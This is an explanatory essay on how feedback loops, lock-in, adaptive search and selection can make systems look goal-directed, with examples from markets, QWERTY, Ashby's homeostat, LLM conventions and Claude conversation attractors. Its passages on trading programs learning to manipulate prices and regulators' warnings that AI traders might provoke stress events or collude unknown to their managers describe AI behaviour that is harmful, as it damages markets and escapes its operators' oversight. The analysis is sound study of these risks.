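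The trained program bought shares, pushed the price up, sold slowly and then waited before starting again. Each cycle lasted about 222 days, and the program completed 8 to 11 of them per run. Over a run of 2,000 trading days, or about eight years, it earned 37.7% on average, which is roughly 4% a year. Buying the stock and holding it lost 33.4%.

The main version's score also included a bonus for completing cycles, which weakens the claim that the program discovered them on its own. However, when Zhou and colleagues trained it again on profit alone, it still produced 6 to 11 cycles and made more money. They also removed features of the market one at a time, including one that had helped the program raise the price. The program's average return stayed between about 37% and 40%, so its profit didn't depend on any one of these features.

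It is less clear that the program was exploiting a crowd. Zhou and colleagues describe it as profiting from predictable herding, but in their simplified equations the price swings were almost as large without the small investors (2.17%) as with them (2.27%). At the settings they used, the investors' orders were about 1/140 the size of the program's. The cycle seems to come mostly from the program's own trading and the rule that turns orders into prices.

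Under that rule, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. When Zhou and colleagues made the effect proportional to the order's size, the self-sustaining cycle disappeared from their equations. They compared only these two rules, so their results don't justify the word "necessary" in their title.

The market was also unusually favorable to a manipulator. The program started with enough money to buy a quarter of the freely traded shares at the initial price, and it had no rivals. The small investors followed the same rule in the ninth cycle as in the first, whereas real investors would probably become suspicious.

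Cartea and his colleagues came closer to real trading in *Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (2023). They worked out when a learning algorithm would start spoofing, and found that conditions on the Nasdaq stock exchange favored it. This is evidence that a real market could reward an algorithm for learning to spoof, but not that any algorithm there has done so. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (2026) provides less evidence about such learning, because it models manipulation by rewarding programs directly for following price trends and trading a lot.

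### Stopping the trader or stopping the loop

In predatory trading, the trader has a goal and uses the cascade to achieve it. If the lender in the earlier example agreed not to force a sale, the predator would have no reason to push the price down. It would look for another way to make money, which might not involve a falling price.

Distinguishing the predator from the cascade matters for prevention. A circuit breaker can end a particular cascade, but the predator can start another when trading resumes. Shutting down the predator ends its attempts to cause cascades, but lenders' rules can still turn a small fall into a series of forced sales, either by accident or because another predator exploits them.

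The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) warned that trading models might learn that "stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and then act to make such events more likely. The models could also collude or manipulate the market without their human managers intending it or knowing about it. The Bank presented this as a future risk because autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely used.

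The Bank's public statements in 2026 emphasized other dangers more. In April, its deputy governor Sarah Breeden told a parliamentary committee that its tests would focus on "herding" that could amplify a selloff, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). She told a central bankers' forum in Portugal that existing rules were "not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. The OECD's *Bank of England Warns of AI Trading Agents' Financial Risks* (2026), a machine-written summary from June, says the Bank was researching "kill switches" for AI. The Bank's July stability report stressed cyberattacks and operational failures, according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026).

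Herding can happen without any trader trying to cause it, so a test designed around herding could miss a program that has learned to start a selloff. Concern about such programs rests on simulations and on what human traders have done. Sarao's programs followed his instructions, so they aren't evidence that a program could learn to do this on its own.

### Could predators make cascades a regular practice?

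In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, competition makes predation milder. Each predator wants to buy back before the others push the price up, so they stop selling sooner. The table applies the model's formulas to markets where a third of the large traders have to sell. Every row has the same total holdings and total buying capacity. "Overshoot" is how far the price falls below its final level.

| Predators | Forced sellers | Overshoot if predators compete | Overshoot if they collude |
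|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $3.33 | $13.33 |
| 6 | 3 | $0.83 | $13.33 |
| 18 | 9 | $0.26 | $13.33 |

Colluding predators would all keep selling until the forced sellers had finished, then buy. Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that the group would act like a single predator with more capital. It would be close to a collective agent, because we could predict when it sells and buys by treating it as one trader. This would not work for competing predators, which start buying while the forced sales are still going on.

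Collusion can't arise spontaneously in the model because the traders don't see one another's trades. Brunnermeier and Pedersen suggest that it might arise if trades were visible, since predators could then punish any predator that bought too early. Simulated pricing programs have learned to respond to a rival's price cut, but forced sales are less frequent and end quickly, so trading programs would have fewer chances to learn.

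Predation could also persist without collusion. Suppose there are three large traders and a 10% chance that one will get into trouble and have to reveal its holdings. By the model's formula, each invests 95% of its capacity beforehand and keeps the rest in reserve. If each had invested less than half, the survivors would have competed to buy the forced seller's shares immediately, and nobody would have preyed on it.

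Traders don't keep enough money in reserve to absorb every forced sale, because idle money pays off only if a crisis lets them buy cheaply. If they did, prices wouldn't overshoot and the reserves would earn too little. Each trader would then invest more, until a forced sale once again led to predation. The vulnerability returns because each trader seeks its own profit, whichever traders are involved, so it resembles Critch's robust processes more than a shared plan.

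But the model covers only one possible crisis. In a real market, predators would need new victims, and lenders and investors could change their behavior after each crisis. Zhou and colleagues leave competing institutions and adaptive investors for later work. A simulation with both could show whether learning programs wait for one another before buying back, as colluding predators would, or rush to buy first, which would make the next fall smaller.

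## Increasing returns and lock-in

When a runaway loop stops, things often go back to roughly where they were, as most share prices did on the afternoon of the flash crash. But some loops leave a lasting change. If each person who adopts a product makes it more attractive to the next, one product can take over a market and keep it, because earlier adoption has made any alternative harder to adopt. Economists call this lock-in, and it is one way a runaway loop might produce a lasting outcome that looks like a pursued target.

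### Drawing balls from an urn

The mathematician George Pólya devised a simple model of this kind of feedback. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, he did so partly to model the spread of infectious disease. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same color. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second red raises it to 3/4.

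This is positive feedback, but neither color takes over. The share of red settles at some fraction, and as *Strongly reinforced Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) explains, every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely. One urn might settle at 31% red and another at 88%. The share settles because each new ball is a smaller part of the total. Adding one ball to an urn of ten can change the share by at most about eight percentage points, but adding one to an urn of a thousand can change it by at most a tenth of a point.

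An outside change can still shift the share after it has settled. If an urn holds 700 red balls and 300 black, and someone adds 100 black ones, red's share falls from 70% to about 64%. On average it then stays at 64%, because nothing in the process moves it back toward 70%.

Stronger reinforcement changes this. Suppose the chance of drawing a color is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After one red draw, the chance of another is 2² ÷ (2² + 1²), or 4/5, and then 9/10. From some point on, every draw is the same color. The exact condition uses the weight *W*(*x*) that a color has when the urn holds *x* balls of it. One color takes over if this sum is finite:

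1/*W*(1) + 1/*W*(2) + 1/*W*(3) + …

With squares the sum is about 1.64. In Pólya's original urn, where *W*(*x*) = *x*, it grows without limit. The takeover can also be immediate. With squares, the chance that the first color drawn wins every later draw is

4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × … ≈ 0.54

The winning color recovers from small disturbances. If an urn holds 990 red balls and 10 black, and someone adds 90 black ones, red's share drops from 99% to 91%. But the chance of drawing red is still about 99%, so red's share climbs back. If someone adds 1,000 black balls instead, black is slightly ahead and becomes the more likely winner.

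### Two technologies and a threshold

The economist W. Brian Arthur applied this kind of feedback to markets in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published the model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order and keep whatever they choose. Half are "R-agents", who naturally prefer A, and half are "S-agents", who prefer B. Both technologies improve as more people adopt them. The economic historian Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives a version with numbers, which amounts to these payoffs:

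| Buyer | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-agent | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of A | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of B |
| S-agent | 8 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of A | 10 + 0.1 × earlier adoptions of B |

At first all buyers choose their favorite, so A's lead over B rises or falls by one at random, as if by coin toss. An S-agent loses 2 points by choosing A over B, but gains back 0.1 for each adoption by which A leads. Once that lead passes 20 (2 ÷ 0.1), S-agents choose A too, so every buyer chooses A and its lead can only grow. The same happens in reverse if B gets more than 20 ahead.

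One technology is certain to win eventually. If buyers who find the two equally attractive choose the one they originally preferred, this takes 21², or 441, purchases on average. A lead of 10 purchases gives A a 74% chance (31/42) of winning. An observer who knows every buyer's preferences can therefore predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one, because the winner depends on the order in which people buy.

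Lock-in also limits what a government can do. When A is 121 ahead, it is worth 10.1 points more than B to an S-agent and 14.1 more to an R-agent. A subsidy of 5 points for B therefore changes nobody's choice, while a subsidy of 15 changes everybody's. If the larger subsidy lasts until B is more than 20 ahead, B keeps the market after the subsidy ends. Arthur concluded that small subsidies would fail and that large ones would drive out the dominant technology, so a government that wanted both technologies to survive would be on a "razor-edge".

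In this example neither technology is better for everyone. Arthur also considered a case in which all buyers have the same preferences. A is worth 10 points to a buyer plus 0.1 for each earlier adoption of A, while B is worth 4 points plus 0.3 for each earlier adoption of B. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone after that. After 90 purchases A is worth 19 points, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had chosen it from the start.

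Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, two economists who dispute that markets often make such mistakes, replied that B's owner could prevent this by selling below cost at first. Arthur's model excludes this remedy because it assumes that nobody owns either technology. In the example, an owner would have to give the first 20 buyers subsidies totaling 63 points before B could compete without them. If the owner waited until A had 90 adopters, the total would be 382.5 points. Because the required subsidy grows as more people adopt A, the remedy depends on someone recognizing early that B will be better. Puffert thinks imperfect foresight is the usual reason real cases are hard to correct.

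### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known example is the standard English keyboard, QWERTY. The economic historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) describes how a Milwaukee printer, Christopher Sholes, rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to stop the metal arms carrying the letters from jamming. The gun manufacturer Remington began making his typewriter in 1873, but by the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Competitors soon offered designs that avoided jamming.

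David attributed QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which was taught on QWERTY keyboards from its start in the late 1880s. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and learners chose the keyboard they expected to find in offices. Typists couldn't easily change their habits, but manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too. David compared this process to a strengthened form of Pólya's urn, in which one color's share approaches 100%.

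He also argued that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". His main evidence was a 1940s US Navy experiment with a keyboard that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. The Navy had reportedly found that faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. They tracked down the Navy study and describe its flaws in *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996). Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak's keyboard and improved by 75%, while 18 who had more training on QWERTY improved by 28%. But the study measured the Dvorak group's improvement from the first test to the last, and the QWERTY group's from the average of the first four tests to the average of the last four. Averaging the first four tests was enough to cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half. Dvorak, who owned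 the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

Liebowitz and Margolis cite other studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6%. Puffert reports an estimate of about 10% from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman. Even a 10% advantage wouldn't make retraining attractive for most people. The Navy's Dvorak group trained for 83 hours. Someone who types for two hours a day and saves 10% of that time would need 415 working days to recover those hours, or 830 days at 5%.

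So the evidence for a costly mistake is weak, but David's account of how QWERTY won is stronger. Puffert says that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed the role of independent typing teachers. They suggested that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves, but did not show that any did so at the time.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) challenges the idea that QWERTY was an accident. It argues that Sholes placed letters on neighboring metal arms only if they rarely occur together in English. Typing a 145,000-word Mark Twain book would make neighboring arms strike in succession 146 times with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. This is good evidence that QWERTY suited the first typewriters, but it doesn't explain why people kept the layout after jamming was no longer a problem. Its survival could still be a case of lock-in.

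### Who defends a locked-in state?

A locked-in market has two features of goal pursuit, since its state persists and recovers from small disturbances. But when a disturbance is large enough to stop people from choosing A, the market switches to B rather than finding another way to keep A dominant. Increasing returns then preserve B just as firmly. The feedback loop reinforces whichever technology is ahead, so A's success can't be its goal.

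People who profit from A do have a reason to favor it. Britain's small coal wagons, which Puffert considers a strong example of inefficient lock-in, show how such a group can form. In the mid-nineteenth century, mines often owned the wagons that carried their coal, and regulations protected the mines from unfair treatment by the railways. By the early twentieth century the wagons were outdated. The historian Scott estimated that replacing them and the facilities built around them would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But a railway that refused to carry an old wagon owed its owner high compensation, and the railway would save little until a large share of the wagons had been replaced. The wagons survived until the government nationalized both the mines and the railways after the Second World War.

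Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the wagons as a convenient way to deliver small loads, although Scott found that few customers benefited from this.

In Puffert's account, the regulations protected the wagons without any campaign by their owners. Suppose a railway had persuaded Parliament to abolish the compensation, and the owners had responded by refusing to sell coal to any railway that banned their wagons. The wagons would then have survived for a new reason after the old one was removed. An observer watching only the wagons might conclude that the rail network was trying to keep them.

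The goal would belong to the owners, and it would be income rather than small wagons. If the government had offered them enough money, they would have given up the wagons. If they had formed an association to represent them all, it might have qualified as a collective agent. Lock-in would have helped create that association by giving many separate owners the same interest and the money to defend it.

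A technology can stay locked in even if nobody deliberately protects it. In David's account, the separate decisions of typists and offices were enough to keep QWERTY in place. He rejected Dvorak's suspicion that typewriter companies had conspired to suppress the Dvorak keyboard because faster typists would need fewer machines.

### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can also settle on a choice that nobody made for them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024 preprint; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes a naming game played by 24 copies of a model. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five interactions, but their instructions didn't mention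 that they belonged to a larger group.

Every group came to agree on one letter. With three of the four models tested, this happened by about the fifteenth round. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others, even when the agents had no initial preference. In a test with only the letters Q and M, agents running on Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time when they had no memory. By the third interaction, a bias had appeared. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 85% of the time, but with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this grew as the agents met, until the group favored M. Testing a single agent without any history would not have revealed this bias.

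Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. With enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched. The share required ranged from 2% of the group (1 agent in 48) to 67% (16 in 24), depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. Earlier experiments with people had found a threshold of about 25%. The figures for different models aren't strictly comparable, because agents in the groups of 48 also had a shorter memory, of three interactions.

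In groups running on Llama 3.1, the weaker convention collapsed without any committed agents. The agents' individual responses explain the collapse, though an observer might think the group was restoring its preferred letter. Each agent tries to match its next partner, and either letter earns the same points. If the researchers banned M, the agents could presumably agree on another letter and lose nothing. The agents' short memory also makes these conventions different from Arthur's market, where A's lead keeps growing. After five interactions, an agent has no record of how long the old convention lasted.

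### Conversations between two copies of Claude

Conversations can also have attractors. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic described a "spiritual bliss" attractor state. When two copies of the model talked without a set task, they tended to move from philosophical discussions of consciousness to expressions of gratitude, and then to spiritual themes, emoji and near silence. According to the passage reprinted by Nautilus, Anthropic did not intentionally train the model to do this.

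The state also appeared in some tests where the model had a specific task or role. *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out?* quotes Anthropic's figure that this happened in about 13% of interactions within 50 turns. The state can therefore draw in conversations that begin with something else. But most of those conversations didn't reach it, and a constant chance of less than 0.3% per turn of entering the state would be enough to produce that figure.

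In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, the interviewer calls the pattern a kind of feedback loop. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it to an AI system repeatedly copying an image until a slight bias turns the picture into a caricature. If each reply were 10% more spiritual than the message before it, the thirtieth reply would be about 17 times as spiritual as the opening message. A bias that small could be hard to notice in a single reply.

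Later models drift toward different subjects. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of Anthropic's tests for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Consciousness was the most common topic for Claude Opus 4 (about 35%) and Sonnet 4 (about 72%). For Opus 4.6 it was "performativity" (about 46%), and for Haiku 4.5 it was the conversation itself (about 50%). A common topic isn't necessarily an attractor, since it could have been there from the first message. But the differences suggest that where a conversation ends up depends on the model, and not just on two copies talking to each other.

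Anthropic also let the models end their conversations, and they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not reached the spiritual stage. This is some evidence that they weren't seeking the blissful state, since a pair trying to reach it would have had a reason to keep talking.

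## The homeostat and stability found by random change

Increasing returns keep a system in whichever state got ahead early. A system can instead leave one state after another until it reaches one that lasts. An observer who sees only how reliably the system returns to that state could easily conclude that it had been seeking it all along.

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at the Barnwood House mental hospital in Gloucester, England, built a machine of this kind, called the homeostat, and described it in 1948. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he used it to argue that a brain could be a machine and still learn to behave in ways that keep an animal alive. His standard example was a kitten that may at first walk almost into a fire but later sits close enough to stay warm without getting burned.

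### Four magnets and 390,625 settings

The homeostat has four identical units, each with a magnet on top that can swing to either side of center. The further a magnet swings, the more current its unit sends to the other three, and this current pushes their magnets. Each connection has a strength and a direction, so a magnet swinging left may push another left or right, hard or gently. Some combinations of connections return the magnets to the center after a push, while others make each movement enlarge the next until the magnets are far off to the side.

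Each unit also has a switch with 25 positions, which set the strength and direction of the currents reaching its magnet. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. The switch stays in place while the magnet is near the center. If the magnet swings out about 45 degrees, the switch moves to another position, and it keeps moving every two or three seconds until the magnet comes back. Four switches give 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations.

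In one run, Ashby connected three units in a ring, so that magnet 1 pushed magnet 2, magnet 2 pushed magnet 3, and magnet 3 pushed magnet 1. He fixed the last connection so that when magnet 3 moved, it always pushed magnet 1 in the opposite direction. He controlled the connection from magnet 2 to magnet 3 by hand, and a switch controlled the one from magnet 1 to magnet 2.

At first, when Ashby pushed magnet 1 down, magnets 2 and 3 followed it down, and magnet 3 then pushed magnet 1 back up. Ashby then reversed the connection from 2 to 3. Any small movement of a magnet now travelled round the ring and pushed that magnet further in the same direction, until one of the magnets crossed its limit. The switch moved to new positions until the ring was stable again. When Ashby repeated his push, magnet 2 moved up instead of down, because the switch had reached a setting that reversed the connection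 from 1 to 2.

| Stage | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | same way | same way | opposite | stable |
| After Ashby's reversal | same way | opposite | opposite | runs away |
| After the switch has moved | opposite | opposite | opposite | stable |

In Maruyama's terms, Ashby's reversal made the number of negative links even, so the loop amplified changes, and the switch made it odd again.

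The machine also coped with changes that Ashby hadn't thought of when he built it. He joined two magnets with a light glass fiber so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable until the switches reached new settings that stabilized it. When he removed the fiber, the system became unstable again, because the new settings worked only with the magnets joined.

### A slow loop around a fast one

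Ashby called such a system ultrastable. It has a fast loop, in which the magnets push one another, and a slow loop, in which the switches change how the magnets push. The slow loop acts only when the fast loop fails to keep a magnet within its limit. Di Paolo (2006) describes an ultrastable system as an ordinary regulator that handles frequent small disturbances and can also reorganize itself after a lasting change in its conditions.

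Ashby compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot connected backward to the ailerons, the flaps that roll an aircraft. The automatic pilot would respond to a slight roll by increasing it, and would never correct itself. A homeostat in its place would also increase the roll at first, but once the roll reached the limit, it would try other connections until one leveled the plane.

Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported Ashby's claim that the homeostat really thinks, but objected that a seesaw, a compass needle and a sunflower also act on their own. The comparison with a compass leaves out the effect of the slow loop. A needle remagnetized the wrong way round would point south from then on, but the homeostat recovered from a similar reversal.

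The homeostat still has attractors. Ashby pointed out that the present positions of its four switches and four magnets together determine everything that follows. The machine seems to change its behavior spontaneously only to an observer who watches the magnets and ignores the switches. The stable settings are attractors of this larger, eight-variable system, and their basins include states with faulty wiring as well as states with displaced magnets.

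By William James's test, the homeostat pursues a goal, since it finds a new way to restore the same outcome when the old way stops working. A runaway helps it do so by carrying a magnet to the limit where the search for a new setting begins. But each setting has no particular relation to the one before, and the machine keeps no record of what worked. If it adapts to one set of conditions and then to another, it usually has to start again from nothing when the first set returns. It also cannot anticipate problems. Ashby imagined a hidden spring that would drag the magnets away whenever they passed through some arbitrary position, and the homeostat would do nothing to avoid that position.

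### Who chose the goal?

An obvious objection is that the goal was Ashby's, since he decided where the limits should be. Taylor had made the same complaint about torpedoes. Ashby's own analysis of how to change a machine's goal supports the objection. Suppose an ultrastable machine keeps a reading between 0 and 10, and a sensor calculates that reading from some outside quantity *a*:

reading = 5*a* − 20

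The machine will find settings that hold *a* between 4 and 6. If someone changes the sensor's formula to 5*a* + 5, the same machine will hold *a* between −1 and 1, so whoever controls the limits or the sensor controls the goal.

Ashby thought that natural selection had set the limits in animals. He described a seven-year-old girl who couldn't feel pain and had broken both elbows without complaint. Several times her mother had smelled burning and found her leaning against a hot stove. The girl could presumably learn as other children do, but without pain she had no signal for when to change what she was doing.

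The objection applies to the goal but not the means. Nobody chose the connection that overcame Ashby's reversal. It remained because it kept the magnets within their limits, and earlier settings had not. That comes close to Wright's requirement that a behavior occur because of the result it tends to produce. The homeostat also meets Nagel's criteria at least as well as a thermostat does. A population of automated agents could likewise find a means that none of its owners had thought of, but something would still have to set the limits.

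### A search that would outlast the universe

Random search works with four units, but Ashby showed that it fails in large systems. He imagined 1,000 parts, each with a 50% chance per second of becoming stable, and asked how long they would all take to become stable. The answer depends almost entirely on whether stable parts can stay stable while the others keep searching.

| How the 1,000 parts become stable | Average time |
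|---|---|
| All in the same second | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁹¹ centuries |
| One after another | 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes |
| Separately, all searching at once | about 11 seconds |

(Ashby gave 8 minutes and half a second for the last two, which don't fit his assumptions. The errors hardly matter beside the first figure.)

Random search also becomes slow when one setting has to suit many environments. If a setting has a one in ten chance of suiting each environment, and the machine takes a second on average to find one that suits a single environment, it needs about a minute and a half to find one that suits three and 3.2 billion centuries to find one that suits twenty. More recently, in *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle used a simulated homeostat to control a simulated robot and reported that adding units increased the time taken.

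Separate parts avoid the long wait, and some animals learn this way. Ashby cites an experiment in which a sea anemone learned to reject paper soaked in meat juice on one side of its mouth, then had to learn again on the other. But parts that never affect each other can't coordinate. Ashby therefore proposed a system whose parts are connected only some of the time. While a part that links two others stays constant, it passes nothing between them, so one can search without upsetting the other. The homeostat didn't work like this, so its success with four units is little evidence of what thousands of tightly connected agents would do.

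### Networks that learn from their own habits

The homeostat also stops at the first setting that keeps the magnets within their limits, even if a better one exists. *Adaptive learning by extremal dynamics and negative feedback* uses the economist Herbert Simon's word for accepting what is good enough, "satisficing". By contrast, in 2011 the computer scientist Richard Watson and his colleagues described networks that find better and better solutions as a whole, even though each unit acts in its own interest.

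*Evolutionary Connectionism*, a later account of this work, explains that it combines two known abilities of Hopfield networks, which are networks of simple connected units. Each unit is in one of two states, and each connection favors either matching or differing states in the two units it joins. One at a time, the units switch to whichever state better fits their connections. The network settles when no unit can improve its fit by switching alone, though another arrangement might be better for all of them. The units' states are then scrambled, and the network settles again.

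The connections also change, much more slowly. After the network settles, each connection shifts a little in favor of what its two units are already doing:

new connection = old connection + small step × (+1 if the units match, −1 if they differ)

This change is selfish because it raises each unit's own score in the current arrangement. It also creates positive feedback by making that arrangement easier to reach next time.

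For example, suppose six agents in two groups of three choose between two options. An agent gains 1 point for each other member of its own group that it matches and half a point for each member of the other group that it matches, and it loses the same amounts for each member it differs from. If all six agree, each earns 3.5 points. If the groups choose opposite options, each agent earns only 0.5, but an agent that switched alone would get −0.5, so the split is stable. When the agents start at random and reconsider one at a time in random order, they end up all agreeing in seven-eighths of runs and split by group in the rest.

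If each connection now changes by 0.01 after each run, connections within a group strengthen every time, while those between groups strengthen in seven runs out of eight and weaken in the other. After about 200 runs, connections within groups have risen from 1 to 3 and those between groups from 0.5 to 2. In a split, an agent's three connections to the other group, each of strength 2, then pull as hard as its two connections within its own group, each of strength 3. Soon afterward the split stops being stable, and the agents agree every time.

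*Can Government Be Self-Organized* explains that larger networks improve because better arrangements tend to have larger basins of attraction, so the network visits them more often and reinforces them more. It can even reach the best arrangement without having visited it before, because good arrangements share features and the connections retain each feature separately. *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks designed to solve propositional satisfiability problems* (2023) emphasizes that the network needs no error or reward signal to improve.

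Whether this counts as optimization by the collective depends on the definition. It does under Flint's, because the network moves from almost any starting point to a small set of good states. But no unit has access to the total score. *What can ecosystems learn* argues that an ecosystem could adapt in the same way without selection between ecosystems, and calls this "not adaptation in a Darwinian sense".

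The improvement also requires that something keep scrambling the states and that the problem stay the same. Without scrambling, the agents will reinforce whatever they reached first, even the split. Suppose the payoffs change after those 200 runs, so that agents gain half a point by differing from the other group and lose half a point by matching it. The split would now earn each agent 3.5 points and agreement only 0.5. But the learned habit outweighs the new payoff (2 − 1 = 1, which still favors matching), so all six would still agree in seven runs out of eight, and further runs would strengthen the habit. A homeostat would start searching if the loss carried a variable past its limit. These networks have no such limit, so although they are better than the homeostat at finding good states, they are worse at abandoning bad ones.

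### Limits and switches among automated agents

A population of automated agents would need an equivalent of the 45-degree limit, and something to change the agents when they crossed it. The limit could be a minimum profit, a budget or a test score. An owner could replace a disappointing program, or software could rewrite an agent's instructions when its score dropped. The changes wouldn't have to be completely random, as long as nobody chose them for their effect on the whole group.

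Researchers don't seem to have tried this with deployed trading or pricing programs. The closest study of a population is probably "Can Government Be Self-Organized", which uses Watson's kind of network to model how the ancient Mexican city of Teotihuacan might have governed itself collectively. It shows that such a government could work in a model, but not that one existed.

In the earlier example, two sellers earn $10 each if both charge the high price and $5 each if both charge the low one. If one undercuts the other, it earns $14 and the other earns $1. Suppose each seller keeps its price after earning at least $8 and otherwise picks one of the two prices by coin toss. The prices are then stable only when both sellers charge the high price. Starting from two low prices, they reach this state in eight rounds on average. If one seller is then forced to cut its price, they return to it in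 ten rounds on average.

Neither seller retaliates or takes the other's profit into account. But if a regulator banned the high price, the same coin tosses would lead them to a slightly lower price that earned each of them $9. This requires that a seller undercut at that price would still earn less than $8. By James's test, the pair would be pursuing a profit of at least $8 for each seller, although each owner set a minimum only for its own seller. If the minimum were $4 instead, a single forced price cut would leave both sellers at the low price permanently.

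## Selection among self-reinforcing processes

The homeostat could find new ways to keep its magnets near the center, but only because Ashby had set the limits. Selection doesn't need anyone to set limits, because the kinds of things that last longer or copy themselves more than others become common, along with whatever helped them do so. This is the route from feedback to purpose that people most often propose for AI.

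The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions for natural selection in 1970. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, give three:

1. Variation: individuals differ in build or behavior.
2. Differential success: some variants survive and reproduce more than others.
3. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents in how well they do.

These conditions don't mention genes, so programs, prompts and business methods can meet them too.

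### Three services and an outage

Suppose that three automated services share a fixed number of servers. Each earns money in proportion to its size and spends it on running more copies of itself, so each is a positive feedback loop. Every ten rounds, an outage destroys part of every service. Service A grows fastest but keeps few backups, while C grows slowest and restores most of its copies. From one outage to the next, each service would multiply by:

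- A: 1.30¹⁰ × 0.1 ≈ 1.4
- B: 1.25¹⁰ × 0.3 ≈ 2.8
- C: 1.20¹⁰ × 0.8 ≈ 5.0

Because the servers are limited, only the ratios between these numbers matter. All three services start with a third of the servers.

| Service | Growth per round | Left after an outage | Share after 1 outage | After 3 | After 5 | After 50 rounds with no outages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 15% | 2% | 0.2% | 86% |
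| B | 25% | 30% | 31% | 15% | 5% | 12% |
| C | 20% | 80% | 54% | 83% | 94% | 2% |

After the fifth outage, one service, C, holds nearly all the servers and rebuilds itself whenever something damages it. An observer who arrived then could predict this behavior well by assuming that C wants to survive. Nobody gave C that aim, but services that rebuilt themselves badly have almost disappeared. C's backups are common because they keep C going, which comes close to meeting Wright's requirement that a behavior occur because of its result.

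C still has only one way to recover. If an outage also destroyed its backups, it would shrink like the others, so it fails William James's test. But suppose copying is slightly inaccurate, and a few copies of C happen to store their backups with a second company. If the first company fails, those copies survive and refill the servers. Each copy follows a fixed rule, but the population has recovered in a new way. It adapts by losing the members whose rules fail, rather than by rewiring a single machine as the homeostat did. Like the homeostat, it can't plan ahead, so C would have disappeared if no copy had already been using the second company.

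Selection protects only whatever gets copied. If a version of C stopped serving customers and somehow spread faster, it would replace the useful version.

### Loops that compete, and their parasites

The chemists Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster studied competition between loops in *The Hypercycle*, a series of papers from 1977 and 1978 about the origin of life. Early molecules probably copied themselves inaccurately. If each letter has a 1% chance of being copied wrong, a molecule of 100 letters copies perfectly about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), but one of 1,000 letters does so only about one time in 23,000. Long molecules would therefore lose their information. Eigen and Schuster proposed that several short molecules could share the information by forming a ring, which they called a hypercycle, where each molecule helped to copy the next and the last helped to copy the first.

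Each molecule in a hypercycle, or ring, copies itself faster when there are more of the molecules that help it. Doubling the whole ring therefore quadruples its total growth, much as in the urn where the chance of drawing a color depends on the square of its number of balls. Suppose that an old ring has 990 molecules and a new ring has 10, but the new ring's molecules are ten times as good at helping each other. Growth per molecule is proportional to 990 in the old ring and to 10 × 10, or 100, in the new one, so the old ring wins even though its molecules help each other less effectively. If growth per molecule didn't depend on numbers, the new ring would grow ten times as fast as the old one and take over. Competition between such loops can therefore end in lock-in, with no further improvement.

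A hypercycle can also collapse from within. The biologist John Maynard Smith pointed out in 1979 that a parasite, a molecule that benefits from the ring's help without helping any other member, can spread through the ring. Suppose a parasite competes with one member for help and makes 10% more copies per round. If it starts with one molecule for every thousand of that member, it equals that member in number after about 73 rounds. Eventually the member dies out, the next molecule in the ring gets no help, and the whole ring fails. The parasite dies too, because selection favored it at every step regardless of the eventual result.

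Separation can protect hypercycles from parasites. In 1991 Maarten Boerlijst and Pauline Hogeweg simulated molecules that moved slowly across a surface, and found that hypercycles formed rotating spirals that resisted parasites. Putting hypercycles in separate compartments also helps, because a compartment full of parasites dies and healthy compartments can replace it.

### Breeding or wild evolution

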